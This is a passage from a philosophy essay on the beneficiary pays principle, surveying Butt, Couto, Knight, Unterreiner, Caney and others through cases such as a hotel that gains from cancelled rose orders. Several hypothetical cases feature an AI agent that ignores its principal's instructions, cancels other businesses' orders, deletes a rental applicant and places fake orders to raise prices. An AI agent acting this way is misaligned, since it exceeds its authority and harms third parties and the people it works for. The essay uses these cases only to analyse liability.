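Duus-Otterström calls his other answer *weak restitution*. Ordinary restitution returns property to its owner, while weak restitution gives a benefit to whoever would have had it if nobody had done wrong, even if they never owned it. Suppose Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, the best candidate, and Sam gets the job. Sam would otherwise have taken a job paying 20% less. Adam has no property right in the salary for a job he never did. But he would have had that job without the bribe, and Duus-Otterström thinks Sam's extra pay in some sense belongs to Adam.

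He accepts that this applies quite widely. On his view, if one country invades another and destroys its oil facilities, a third country that sells its own oil for more as a result has a special reason to help the one that was attacked. Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland, the philosophers who devised the example, think the third country has no such reason, because the two countries were not in anything like a contest with rules. The hotel is in a similar position to the third country, since its cheap roses would otherwise have gone to the shop. Anyone who thinks the third country may keep its windfall will probably say the same about the hotel.

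These arguments are meant to show only that a beneficiary has *some* extra reason to favour the victim of the wrong she benefited from. Duus-Otterström thinks that other people's basic needs would easily outweigh it. He also assumes that the principle is about correcting wrongs. *On corrective and distributive requirements* argues instead that the principle is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens should be shared. If so, it is harder to explain why Clare should choose Bob over David, who is just as badly off.

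### The far end of the causal chain

Couto (2018) argues in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* that people who accept strict liability should take the beneficiary pays principle more seriously. In her example, a careful motorcyclist hits Betty after someone pushes her into the road and flees the country. Betty misses the final interview for a very good job, so Jennifer, a weaker candidate, gets it. Strict liability would make the motorcyclist pay Betty, and the beneficiary pays principle would make Jennifer pay. Both are innocent, but both are causally connected to Betty's injury, the motorcyclist at the start of the chain and Jennifer at the end. If a causal connection can be enough to make him pay, perhaps it can be enough to make her pay too.

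Couto rejects the argument that when some innocent person has to bear a loss, it might as well be somebody other than the victim, because it gives no reason to choose Jennifer in particular. The same argument would equally support a rule that sent Betty's bills to everyone who shares her birthday.

Couto's preferred argument starts with people who cause harm blamelessly. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort him, but we would have doubts about a driver who got over it as easily as a passer-by. The legal philosopher John Gardner explained why people in such cases might still owe something. If you had a reason not to do something and you do it anyway, even blamelessly, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, which may be to repair the damage. Couto suggests that when the wrongdoer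 is gone, this reason might pass to whoever holds the benefits, since the benefits exist only because of the wrong.

To test this, she imagines terrorists who decide that if they injure enough people, they will send cheques for €10,000 to ten people chosen at random. If you received one, she thinks, you would feel that you owed the victims something, or at least a strong justification for keeping it. Most people probably would, but the feeling might arise because the cheques are part of the terrorists' scheme. Bazargan-Forward describes a case where the gain is not part of the scheme. A bomb diverts a man on his way to work, and he happens to find a $100 bill on the new route. He too has gained because of a terrorist attack, but few people would expect him to send the $100 to the injured. Couto claims only that benefiting from an injustice is one of the causal connections that can create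 a duty, not that every causal connection does. The case of the $100 bill suggests that even this category is too broad.

The lorry driver also did something, whereas Jennifer only received a job. Couto replies that people can cause harm passively, as when someone sitting quietly on a bench startles a jogger, who falls. She adds that a beneficiary acts when she decides to keep what she has received. A harder objection is that a beneficiary's connection to the wrong may call only for regret. Couto argues that even then a beneficiary differs from a bystander, because she owes the victim an expression of regret, while a bystander who offers one is only being kind. That may be true, but an expression of regret from the hotel would do little to make up the rival shop's $1,500 shortfall.

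Couto concludes only that people who accept this kind of argument for strict liability have a strong initial reason to accept its counterpart for beneficiaries. Many people instead support strict liability for practical reasons, such as encouraging manufacturers to be careful, and they can consistently let Jennifer keep her salary.

### A service the victim never agreed to

Suppose a ton of bricks blocks the way to a river. A woman who wants to reach the water has them dumped on a stranger's land, and removing them will cost the landowner $7,500. A man who lives by the river knew nothing about this, but he can now reach the water too.

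Bazargan-Forward would say that the woman has forced a service out of the landowner. He thinks victims can claim the value of such a service as well as the cost of the damage. Suppose access to the river is worth $1,000 to the woman and $2,000 to the man. The landowner can then claim $10,500 in all. The woman owes $7,500 for the damage she did and $1,000 for her share of the benefit. The man owes $2,000 because his benefit adds that much to the value of the forced service.

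This explains why the man should pay the landowner and not some other victim, as Bazargan-Forward's version of the principle requires. The account also fits the hotel fairly well. The rival shop had to give up roses, and getting 300 of them was worth $200 to the hotel. But on this account the hotel would owe the $200 even if the florist had paid for the ruined wedding in full, because the value of the service is owed on top of compensation for the loss. Butt, and Barry and Wiens, would let the hotel keep its money in that case.

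The weak point is the claim that the man by the river is responsible for adding to the debt. He did nothing to add to it unless benefiting counts as doing something, and the argument was supposed to establish that it should. It can also be hard to say what a service is worth. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a trespasser takes a shortcut across a meadow to catch a bus to a film premiere. Tickets are worth $500, but she would have paid $10,000 to be there. If the owner can claim whatever the shortcut was worth to her, he might get thousands of dollars for a trespass that did no harm.

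Bazargan-Forward counts only what he calls "non-generative" benefits, apparently to exclude what people gain from a benefit through their own later efforts. If so, when someone gets into Harvard Law School because a stranger bribed the committee to reject a better applicant, the millions they later earn through hard work would not count.

### How far the duty goes

Beneficiaries owe less under Butt's version of the principle than its critics sometimes suppose. Butt worked through the sums in Fullinwider's driveway example. Your neighbour paid £500 for resurfacing that ended up on your drive. You like the result and would gladly have paid £200 for it, but not £500. Making you pay £500 would leave you worse off than if the wrong had never happened, so you would become a victim too. If you pay £200, you are no worse off, and the principle doesn't entitle your neighbour to recover the remaining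 £300 from you.

You might also spend the money before you learn the truth. In Barry and Wiens' version, a note tells you that the new driveway is a gift from a friend, so you spend the $2,000 you had saved for one on a holiday. When your neighbour turns up, you cannot repay her without great hardship. Barry and Wiens think you still owe her something, perhaps the amount, say $600, that you would have been willing to spend on the holiday if you had also had to pay for the driveway.

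Butt normally asks the beneficiary to pay only when the wrongdoer cannot, but in a footnote to his earlier article he allows for exceptions. A fairly minor wrong might by chance cost one person a fortune and make another rich, and it is not obvious that the wrongdoer should then pay for all of it, even if she can. AI agents could make such cases more common. A florist who carelessly tells an agent to get roses at any cost has done something wrong but not terrible, and an agent that works fast and has access to enough accounts could move a great deal of money between strangers before she notices.

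The duty also ends once the victim has recovered the loss, no matter who paid. If a public fund compensates the rival shop, the hotel owes the shop nothing. But Barry and Wiens think a beneficiary may then owe something to whoever covered the loss.

A beneficiary who does nothing until then, though she knows that nobody else will help the victim, is in Butt's view a wrongdoer herself and may end up owing more than she did at first. He also thinks that people should look into where their advantages came from. A hotel can't reasonably be expected to investigate every bargain, but if a wholesaler that had sold out offers it 300 roses without explanation, it should perhaps call to ask where they came from.

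### Blame without force

Some people agree that refusing your neighbour would be shabby but will not call paying an obligation. Butt thinks the word "obligation" may put them off because it suggests that someone could make you pay. He borrows the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's example of a man beside a swimming pool who could save a drowning child with one hand, without leaving his chair, but does nothing. Murphy called the man "moral slime" even though he did not think the man had violated the child's rights.

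Butt therefore offers a fallback, the *Modified Beneficiary Principle*, under which people can be "morally blameworthy for failing to disgorge in compensation" the benefits they involuntarily receive from a wrong that harmed someone else. Some libertarians believe that nobody may force you to help others unless you agreed to. They can accept this version because it doesn't address force. It will not persuade someone who thinks that handing over the envelope is, like giving to charity, good but not required. Butt admits that he may have no further argument to offer some of these people.

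He has a separate reason for thinking the law should not get involved. A court would have to decide how much you had gained, and the value of a peacock-shaped hedge depends on whether you like peacocks. You could say you preferred the hedge as it was, and nobody could prove you wrong. Lawyers call this *subjective devaluation*. The legal scholar Peter Birks, whom Butt quotes, observed that some people like their poodles permed and others abhor it. If courts guessed, they would sometimes make people pay for things they never wanted, as David Hume complained when a contractor billed him for repairs he had not ordered. Money is the exception, because hardly anyone can claim that receiving cash did them no good.

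Butt is less worried about large groups. Individual tastes matter less when a whole country has become richer or its people live longer, and a community can also debate and vote to hold itself liable. In his earlier article he says much the same about companies, whose gains are easier to judge in material terms. The hotel is a company, and its accountant could work out the $200 from two price lists. The woman who moved to the front of the pilates queue is more like the owner of the peacock. She could say she had hoped not to get in, and a court couldn't tell whether that was true.

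## What are the main objections, and can they be answered?

The woman at the front of the pilates queue could refuse to pay, whatever her tastes, because she never asked to move up. She may think it absurd that somebody else's wrong could put her in debt.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

Hume thought the same about the repairs to his house. According to Butt, Hume argued in court that if he had to pay, tradesmen could repair whatever they liked in Edinburgh and then bill the unsuspecting owners, an idea he called "altogether untenable".

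Hume was surely right about the tradesmen. But his contractor chose to do the work and hoped to be paid, whereas the rival shop never chose to supply the roses. Making people like Hume pay would give contractors a reason to repair more houses uninvited, but making the hotel pay gives no shop a reason to lose 800 roses. A dishonest seller might deliver goods to strangers and blame a faulty agent, but that seller would not be a victim, so the beneficiary pays principle would give it no claim.

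Fullinwider's driveway is a better test, because the neighbour who paid for it really is a victim. The case comes from the debate about preferential hiring, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had defended in 1973 using an early form of the principle. Fullinwider thought you would owe your neighbour nothing. Butt later replaced the driveway with a hedge because your neighbour paid for the driveway's materials. If she still owns some of the tarmac, you might owe her for that reason alone.

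Butt's main reply is that you do choose whether to keep the benefit. But as with the woman in the queue, that choice matters only if you already have some reason to give the benefit up. If a company posts you a book you never ordered, most people would say you may keep it. So the reply depends on one of the positive arguments, such as Butt's point about condemning a wrong while keeping its proceeds.

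You also can't return a driveway. You can only pay for it, which means somebody else has in effect decided how you spend your money. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Butt quotes, describes this as pushing people along their "indifference curves". An indifference curve connects all the combinations of goods that a person values equally. If you value the driveway at exactly £200 and pay £200 for it, you are no worse off by your own standards, but you might reasonably have wanted to make that decision yourself. The hotel has little reason to make this objection, because it was going to buy roses anyway and its gain is in money.

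Some people hold the broader view that we acquire special duties to others only through our own voluntary acts. If they mean only that nobody may *force* us to help, the hotel might still have a duty to pay. If they mean that we have no duty to help unless we have taken one on, they must also excuse the man beside the swimming pool. Anyone who accepts this can consistently excuse the hotel too.

For everyone else, the objection "I didn't ask for it" is a reason to limit the duty. It supports Butt's rule that a beneficiary should never end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened. It also supports caution about charging people for benefits they can neither sell nor return.

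### Why this payer, and why this victim?

The hotel might accept that people can owe things they never agreed to and still ask why it should be the one to pay. Plenty of other businesses had a lucky week, and some could spare $200 more easily. Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the beneficiary pays principle altogether. He thinks the shared cause of the benefit and the harm is a "quite superficial reason" for a beneficiary to favour one victim over other people in need.

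Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, suggests why the principle nevertheless seems attractive. He defends a form of luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of luck they did not choose to risk. On Butt's island, one farmer's crop doubled and another's failed, though neither farmer caused this. A luck egalitarian will ask the lucky farmer to help the unlucky one whether or not anyone diverted the river. So the examples philosophers use to support the beneficiary pays principle support Knight's view equally well.

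The two views give different answers when some of the good or bad luck did not come from a wrong. Suppose a wrong gives an innocent man an extra $10,000 a year and leaves its victim with an income of $10,000. Another woman has the same low income because she inherited few marketable talents. If the man gives his whole gain to the victim, the victim has $20,000 and the other woman still has $10,000. Knight would rather each woman had $15,000. He also asks why only the man should pay if somebody else is just as well off because of inborn talent.

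Knight applies the same reasoning to toys. A child gives his toy to a friend, mistakenly thinking it is hers, and another child has a toy that fell out of the sky. Knight says he would need a good reason to take the friend's toy away when he could make the two lucky children share. Most parents would reply that the toy belongs to the first child. Knight thinks this begs the question, because nobody has shown that our present property rules are just. That is a fair challenge to someone defending a large inheritance, but we don't seem to need a full defense of property rules before returning a child's toy.

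Duus-Otterström replies that the beneficiary's duty is about correcting wrongs, not making people's shares fair. A thief who steals a billionaire's car should return it even if the theft made the distribution of wealth fairer. He appeals to two aims, defeating an unjust plan and putting a benefit back where it would have been, and both correct the wrong. So he would favour the victim over the equally poor woman, but not over someone much poorer. In that case he would only regret that the wrong went uncorrected.

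This is a good answer, but it makes the principle much less demanding. A hotel manager who gave the $200 to a food bank could say that she had weighed the shop's claim and found it too weak. The answer also fails if, as *On corrective and distributive requirements* argues, the principle makes sense only as a matter of fair shares.

Even people who want to correct wrongs may disagree about which victim to help. Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, thinks that innocent people should give up gains that a wrongdoer meant them to have, but he doesn't think the money must go to the victim who lost it. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, finds his argument persuasive. If an embezzler takes equal sums from two people, puts one victim's money into a stranger's account and spends the other's on wine, it seems unfair to repay only the first victim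 just because the second one's money was spent.

Suppose, in a similar case, the florist's agent cancels two shops' orders, and the hotel gets one shop's roses while the other's wilt in the warehouse. The hotel could reasonably split its $200 between the shops, much as the creditors of a bankrupt business share what is left. Parr's view would also allow the hotel to share the money with victims of an unrelated wrong, but whether it should is less obvious.

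None of this explains why the hotel should pay and not a richer business. Heyward (2021), writing about the costs of climate change, argues that the beneficiary pays principle is superfluous if it merely supplements or limits principles about who caused the problem and who can afford to help. She thinks it could still have a role, but only as an independent principle on a par with those two. This is awkward for Butt, who normally turns to beneficiaries only when the wrongdoer cannot pay. Defenders of his view have to explain why they would then turn to the hotel before a richer business.

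Part of Butt's answer is that a government and a hotel manager are in different positions. A government could treat gains from wrongs as one more kind of luck and redistribute them along with the rest. Duff, in *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, reports that Knight's 2025 book goes further and would have the state also compensate people for bad luck they chose to risk, such as gambling losses. The manager cannot set up such a scheme. She has to decide what to do about one shop, in a society where people mostly bear their own losses unless there is a specific reason to shift them to someone else.

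Knight's argument doesn't give the hotel an excuse for keeping the money, either. The hotel was lucky and the shop was unlucky, so a luck egalitarian would normally want the hotel to help. Under the argument, other lucky people would share the cost and other unlucky people would share the money. It is therefore a strong objection to the claim that the hotel alone must pay this shop alone, but it does little to defend a hotel that wants to pay nobody.

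### Plans that people build on what they have

People also make plans that depend on what they have, and they may suffer badly if somebody later takes it away. Suppose a letting company's AI agent wrongly deletes an applicant from the list for a cheap flat. Lena, who was next on the list, moves in and saves $300 a month, so she cuts her working hours and starts training as a nurse. Two years later the other applicant, who has paid $7,200 more in rent elsewhere, finds out what happened and asks Lena for the money.

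Lena has saved $7,200 in rent, but she doesn't have it in the bank. Without the flat, she would have kept working full time. Paying now might mean leaving the course, so it would be much harder on her than paying in the first month. As Duus-Otterström notes, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron used this kind of attachment to explain how time can weaken a claim to correct an old injustice, since the new possessor gets used to a thing and starts to plan her life around it.

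Some climate theorists proposed charging beneficiaries because of a similar worry about fairness. Scientists did not agree about the dangers of greenhouse gases until around 1990, by which time people had already produced roughly half of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and it seemed unfair to charge polluters for damage they couldn't have foreseen. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, argues that the shift to beneficiaries may not be justified, because the fairness considerations that protect ignorant polluters also apply to innocent beneficiaries. Lena could make the same complaint, because she had no more reason to suspect a deleted application when she cut her hours than a factory owner in 1900 had to worry about the climate.

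But the other applicant had plans too. Perhaps she also wanted to train as a nurse, and could not afford to because her rent was higher. The agent's mistake upset her plans without her consent, and it would be odd to protect only the lucky person's plans. Respect for autonomy gives each woman a claim, so it probably favours a compromise, such as Lena paying a smaller sum in instalments after she qualifies.

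The complaint is also much weaker if the victim comes forward quickly. If the applicant had written to Lena in the first week, she would have had few plans to disrupt, and any she made after receiving the letter would have been at her own risk. Courts address some of these problems through the defence of change of position. The hotel has little to complain about even if the claim comes late, since nobody there is likely to have made plans that depended on $200.

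### People who profit from wrongs they oppose

In the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*, the tobacco lobbyist Nick Naylor appears on television with a 15-year-old cancer patient and an anti-smoking campaigner named Ron Goode. Naylor accuses Goode of wanting the boy to die because such deaths increase his organisation's budget. The accusation is outrageous, but Naylor may well be right that the deaths increase the budget.

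The people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes those who most oppose it, which Unterreiner calls the *paradox of the benefiting Samaritan*. A newspaper that fiercely criticises an unjust president may attract thousands of new subscribers. A director about to release a patriotic film about hunting terrorists may become rich because a real attack sends people to the cinema. A company that helps businesses supervise their AI agents may get more customers every time an agent does something terrible. If gaining from a wrong creates a duty to give up the gain, they all seem to have that duty, yet hardly anyone thinks that Goode should hand his salary to smokers.

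Unterreiner wants to let Goode keep his salary without giving up the idea that it can be wrong to benefit from injustice. He thinks three existing theories cannot do both. Butt's principle requires payment only if there is a victim to compensate. Suppose a regime murders an entire people, melts down their belongings and gives the gold to another group. Nobody is left to compensate, but it would still be wrong for the recipients to spend the gold on swimming pools.

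Parr's view covers only gains that the wrongdoer intended. Unterreiner imagines a mob boss who leaves his fortune in trust for his granddaughter, but whose corrupt lawyer steals it and buys vintage cars. The lawyer has no better right to the money than the granddaughter would have had, even though the boss never meant him to have it. The political theorist Avia Pasternak holds that people who choose to benefit from a wrong may owe its victims more than they gained. Unterreiner finds this too strict, because it would apply to Goode, who could have gone to work for an insurance company.

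Unterreiner's own answer is the *use principle*, which holds that what voluntary beneficiaries owe depends on why they acquired the benefit, and that the wrong lies in using it to enrich themselves. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which says that people may sometimes cause something bad as a side effect of pursuing a good aim, even if it would be wrong to cause it deliberately. The doctrine can permit a pilot to bomb an arms depot, knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die, if the target is important enough, but it doesn't permit a pilot to kill 100 civilians in order to spread terror.

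Unterreiner then imagines that a reporter finds Goode's diary. In it, Goode celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because more donations will follow, and he looks forward to a raise and a holiday in Cancún. This Goode has done the same work as the sincere one, but Unterreiner thinks only this one owes something, which might be anything from one cent to his whole salary.

A case from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros suggests that motives can affect whether someone owes compensation. An attacker is about to do someone 12 units of harm, and you can prevent it only by doing 7 units of harm to the victim yourself. You seem to owe him nothing if you act to spare him the greater harm, but you do seem to owe him something if you act because you hate him and want to be the one to hurt him.

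The diary certainly makes Goode a worse person, but it is harder to believe that it makes him owe compensation. Unlike you in Tadros's case, Goode has injured nobody. The use principle may also apply to too many people. A locksmith earns part of her living by repairing locks after burglaries, and she may do the job mainly for the money. Unterreiner could say that she aims to earn money by repairing locks, not by means of the burglaries. But the Goode who wrote the diary also earns his salary by campaigning. He differs from the locksmith in hoping for more deaths, and we can blame him for that without making him pay.

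Defenders of the beneficiary pays principle have a simpler answer to the paradox. Goode's employer pays him for his work, and smokers have no more claim to his wages than John had to the money he paid Susan for a replacement car. The film director is a harder case, because he would have done the same work without the attack, which multiplied his takings. Even so, the victims of the attack don't seem to have a claim to his ticket sales.

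The paradox is therefore a reason to reject the crude claim that everyone who gains from a wrong must pay. But it does little to excuse the hotel, which did nothing to earn its discount. The use principle doesn't settle what the hotel owes either, since it concerns people who choose to benefit. Unterreiner offers it as an addition to Butt's principle and accepts that someone who holds the benefits of a wrong may have to compensate its victims, regardless of motive.

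### Better off than what?

We have counted the hotel's gain as $200, because it would have paid that much more for roses elsewhere. But this assumes that buying roses elsewhere is the right comparison. Suppose that the florist told her agent to get roses by any means. The day before it cancelled the rival shop's order, the agent placed and withdrew fake orders for lilies, which pushed up the price, and the hotel paid $250 more than usual for the lilies it needed. Suppose also that if the agent hadn't cancelled the rival shop's order, it would have cancelled a caterer's, and the hotel would have got the same bargain.

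| Compared with | The hotel's gain |
|---|---|
| What would probably have happened without this cancellation: the agent cancels the caterer's order instead | $0 |
| The same events, but with nobody's order cancelled | $200 |
| The same events, with no cancellations and no fake orders | −$50 |

Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, discuss several baselines of this kind. The usual test compares how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been. If "otherwise" means what would probably have happened, the test gives $0 in this example. This can't be right for our purposes, because the florist's willingness to wrong the caterer has nothing to do with what the hotel owes the shop. The test also implies, oddly, that a badly underpaid worker benefits from his own exploitation if the alternative was no job at all.

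Butt avoids this by comparing the real world with one in which the people involved had dealt with each other justly and by consent. By that comparison, the worker is worse off than he should have been. The hotel is also worse off, by $50, if we count the fake orders as well. Making it pay the shop $200 would leave it $250 worse off than if the florist had behaved properly. It seems more reasonable to treat the hotel as another of the florist's victims.

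However, on Butt's baseline, some businesses that profited from apartheid may not count as having benefited from it. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa argued that, all things considered, they would have done better without apartheid. Even if they were right, Barry and Kirby think it appropriate for those businesses to have special duties because they profited from the regime. Barry and Kirby suggest that a person can also benefit by being in a good state that something caused, even if she would have been better off without it. On this account, the hotel benefited by getting cheap roses. But we can't use this account to calculate how much it benefited, because a price is cheap only in comparison with another price.

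No single baseline gives the right answer in all these cases, so we have to make a moral judgement before we can measure the gain. The same difficulty comes up in taxation. Voyiakis, in *The moral force of the benefit principle*, includes a "non-objectionable baseline" among the five ideas he thinks give benefit-based taxes their moral appeal. The need for a prior moral judgement is a serious problem for anyone who hoped benefit would be a neutral test of who should pay. Many cases involving AI agents will be easier than those in the table, though. If an agent does one wrong thing at a known time and what it moved has a market price, most plausible baselines will give the same gain.

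Cases like the cancelled roses also avoid a problem that troubles climate theorists. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today is better off than she would otherwise have been. Last week's cancellation did not determine who exists today, so people can be better off because of it.

Gains can also spread far from the original wrong. The hotel might spend its $200 on a singer, who meets a record producer there and becomes famous. Unterreiner's example of Jenny is similar to that of the man whom a bomb diverted past a $100 bill. An armed robbery delays Jenny's train, and she uses the fifteen minutes to buy a lottery ticket that wins a million dollars. She hardly owes the winnings to the victims of the robbery.

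Counting only a wrong's most immediate effects would exclude Jenny but may exclude too much. In another of Unterreiner's examples, a fleeing robber drops his loot in an empty lot. Three weeks later Robert, who has since lost his job, started an art degree and moved flat, takes an unusual route and finds it. Many things had to happen after the robbery for Robert to be there, yet he clearly has the proceeds of a robbery.

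Butt points out that we already face this problem when we decide how much wrongdoers should pay for the remote effects of their actions, and he suggests applying whatever rule we adopt there to beneficiaries too. An American case from 1899, which Unterreiner mentions in a note, offers one possible rule. A badly maintained tree fell on a passing train and injured its operator. The tree's owner blamed the operator for speeding, since a slower train would not have reached that spot at that moment. But going faster does not make a train more likely to be under a falling tree, and the court rejected the owner's argument because it was the "merest chance" that the operator's speed had brought him there.

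We could ask the same about gains. Cancelling an order for scarce roses makes it likely that the next buyer on the list will get some, so the hotel's saving counts. A passenger's lottery win after a train delay does not count, because delays don't make passengers more likely to win. A singer's rise to fame after an agent buys a hotel cheap roses does not count either, because such purchases don't usually make singers famous. This test leaves some cases unclear, as does every test that courts use for harm.

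A victim would still need evidence to make beneficiaries pay. Some climate theorists preferred charging beneficiaries to charging polluters, partly because it is hard to show that emissions caused a particular flood. García-Portela argues that both principles face this difficulty, because if the beneficiaries' money is meant for people harmed by the same activity that enriched them, somebody has to show that the activity caused the harm. If several agents together caused the rival shop to lose its roses and nobody kept proper records, the shop may find it as hard to trace who gained as to prove who was at fault.

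## Does benefiting create a duty when nobody did wrong?

Suppose the rival shop can prove that the hotel saved $200 because an agent cancelled the shop's order. If nobody wronged the shop, the hotel can still reply that the beneficiary pays principle does not apply. That would be a serious limitation, because cases where nobody is to blame were one of the main reasons for asking beneficiaries to pay.

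In one version of the roses case, the florist was careful but the agent ignored her instructions. Suppose the developer and the wholesaler were careful too, and nobody could have foreseen the cancellation. As before, the shop lost $1,500, the florist made $400 and the hotel saved $200. Now suppose the same order was deleted because lightning struck the wholesaler's computer. The wholesaler's system then offered the roses to the florist and the hotel, who made the same gains. Anyone who thinks the hotel owes the shop something in the agent case but nothing in the lightning case has to explain the difference.

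### Can an AI agent violate a right?

One possible difference is that the agent violated the shop's rights, even though nobody was to blame. People can certainly violate rights without being to blame. Legal scholar George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) describes a man who honked his horn in thick fog to warn a tug away from the shore. By coincidence, the tug's captain was expecting a signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. In another case, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, with pedestrians nearby.

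Fletcher thinks both men had an excuse, but he distinguishes an excuse from a justification. If we justify what someone did, as in self-defence, we accept that he was entitled to do it, so the person he harmed has no claim. If we only excuse him, we accept that we couldn't fairly have expected more of him, but this "leaves the right of the victim intact". The victim is then entitled to compensation, but the person who caused the harm does not have to pay it. Fletcher suggests that such victims might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme. A defender of the beneficiary pays principle could suggest that beneficiaries should compensate them.

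But the man with the horn and the cab driver were people, and people have duties to one another. If the shop has a right to have its order left alone, other people have a duty to leave it alone. Lightning has no duties, so it can destroy the order without violating any right. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, explain that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. Wherever the law has settled the matter, AI systems are objects. When an object does harm, the law either traces the harm to a subject or treats it as an "act of god". So if a court cannot trace the cancellation to a person, it will have to treat the agent much like the lightning.

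Morality need not follow the law here, and the agent does differ from lightning, because it was pursuing a goal and had an instruction it could have applied to the shop's order. But a dog that takes a steak from a butcher's counter is also pursuing a goal, and may be disobeying its training. We would normally say that the owner should pay for the steak, not that the dog wronged the butcher. An agent presumably can't violate a right unless it is bound by a duty, and being able to follow an instruction doesn't show that it is. Some future systems may have duties, and Alexander and colleagues think that treating all future systems as objects could make the law increasingly incoherent. It would still be odd if the shop's claim to $200 had to wait until we settled whether AI agents can have duties.

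Alternatively, the florist may have violated the shop's right through her agent, as the man in the fog harmed the tug with his horn. She was the one who wanted roses, and her attempt to get them caused the shop to lose its order. But he chose to honk, whereas she had told her agent not to do what it did.

Some statements of the beneficiary pays principle don't mention wrongdoing. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* refers to "significant harms inflicted by others". That wording would cover the man with the horn, who harmed the tug without being at fault. It would exclude harm caused by lightning, and it would cover harm caused by an AI agent only if the agent can be one of the "others".

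Whether anybody did wrong may matter less than it seems to. Suppose a faulty vending machine takes your money and gives you nothing, then gives the next customer two cans for the price of one. Nobody violated your rights. But if you are still there, she should probably give you the second can, even if lightning caused the fault, because you paid for it and she did not. Her duty depends on whether you have a claim to the can, and you can have one even if nobody wronged you.

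The rival shop has a weaker claim on the hotel than you have on the other customer, because the hotel paid for its roses and the shop's contract was with the wholesaler. If the shop does have some claim to the $200, it is hard to see why it would lose that claim just because lightning deleted the order.

### Losses that are nobody's fault

Butt suggests that beneficiaries might owe something even when people caused the harm without being able to know its effects, or when it was plain bad luck, such as a lightning strike. His point about condemning a wrong can't support this extension, and he only sketches the different rationale it would need. Most of us regret it when people suffer unexpected losses through no fault of their own. He thinks this may be hard to reconcile with the view that we do nothing wrong by keeping what we gained from such a loss, "when the connection between loss and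 benefit is sufficiently obvious".

An obvious connection between one person's loss and another's gain may not be enough to create a duty, as two floods illustrate. The first washes the topsoil off one farm and leaves it on the farm next door. The second ruins one farmer's apples, so her neighbour can sell his for twice the usual price. Many people would say that the farmer with the extra soil should at least let his neighbour cart some of it back, but far fewer would expect the farmer who sold his apples to share his takings. The first farmer has what his neighbour lost, whereas the second only got a better price. The hotel is somewhere in between, because it got some of the roses that the shop would have had, but its gain was a good price.

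Even if the hotel has a reason to pay, that reason may be too weak to create a duty. Butt says that wrongdoing makes the reasons for compensating victims especially weighty, which implies that they would usually weigh less without it. He gives an example of a weaker reason. A group of Girl Guides spend an afternoon clearing up a park, then leave notes asking neighbours who feel they have benefited to consider a donation. Butt thinks there may be something wrong with giving nothing if, in your own view, you clearly benefited, even though the reasons aren't strong enough to oblige you to pay. A hotel manager who kept the $200 after a true accident might deserve similarly mild criticism.

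The extension also makes it harder to explain why the hotel should help this shop in particular. When someone has wronged the shop, Butt could say that the hotel would take advantage of that wrong by keeping the money. After an accident, their only connection is that the same event was lucky for the hotel and unlucky for the shop, and Knight would say that this is no reason to single out either of them.

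### The factory owner who could not have known

Climate theorists have debated blameless harm on a much larger scale, because people burned coal for generations before they could have known its effect on the climate. *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) considers several reasons for making those emitters pay anyway, including that they would have emitted just as much if they had known. This is plausible, since carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.1% a year in the 1990s and by more than 3% a year between 2000 and 2004, when the danger was well known. Caney still thinks the argument is unfair, because we can't treat people as if they had acted wrongly, however likely it is that they would have. The florist could make the same objection to anyone who argued that she would have used the agent even if she had known the risk.

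Strict liability would avoid speculation about what people would have done, but Caney thinks it goes too far in the victims' favour. Someone who could not have known about a harm can reasonably object to paying for all of it. Caney imagines that you harm people on the other side of the world by treading on a certain spot, and that nobody could expect you to know this. Making you pay seems unfair. But if treading there also benefited you, Caney thinks you can no longer reasonably object to paying up to the amount you gained. He concludes that people who blamelessly caused harm by emitting too much should pay for it, but no more than they gained.

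This is a reasonable compromise for the florist, who would pay the rival shop up to $400. It doesn't apply to the hotel, because Caney's rule is for people who caused the harm. Having benefited only takes away their excuse for not paying, and the hotel doesn't need an excuse because it didn't cause the harm.

Caney deals separately with emissions by people who are now dead. He would ask those who can afford it to pay, and would ask more of people whose wealth came about in ways that endangered the climate. Suppose two women are equally rich, but only one made her fortune through heavy emissions. Both can object that taxing them discourages investment and restricts their freedom, but only the woman whose fortune didn't come from heavy emissions can add that she is entitled to her money because it came about justly. So a person's gains from pollution weaken her case for keeping her money, but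 her ability to pay creates the duty. Caney also refers to the history behind such a fortune as involving injustices. The hotel's history involves none, since it bought its roses in good faith at the price the wholesaler asked.

Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, gives benefit a more direct role. Charging the states that benefited from industrialisation avoids having to work out what earlier emitters knew, or find someone to stand in for a state that no longer exists. But his argument for charging them still depends on an injustice, because it holds that some states used more than their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. A state can do this without being at fault. If two households share a well and one unknowingly drinks more than its share, it seems fair to ask it to make up the difference.

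The roses might be a similar case. Serving customers in the order they book is a way of sharing out scarce stock, and the hotel ended up with roses that this rule had given to the shop. That may be unfair even though everyone behaved well. This is probably the climate debate's best argument for charging the hotel. But it is much weaker for roses than for air, because nobody has a right to an equal share of a wholesaler's stock, and the shop had priority only because it ordered sooner.

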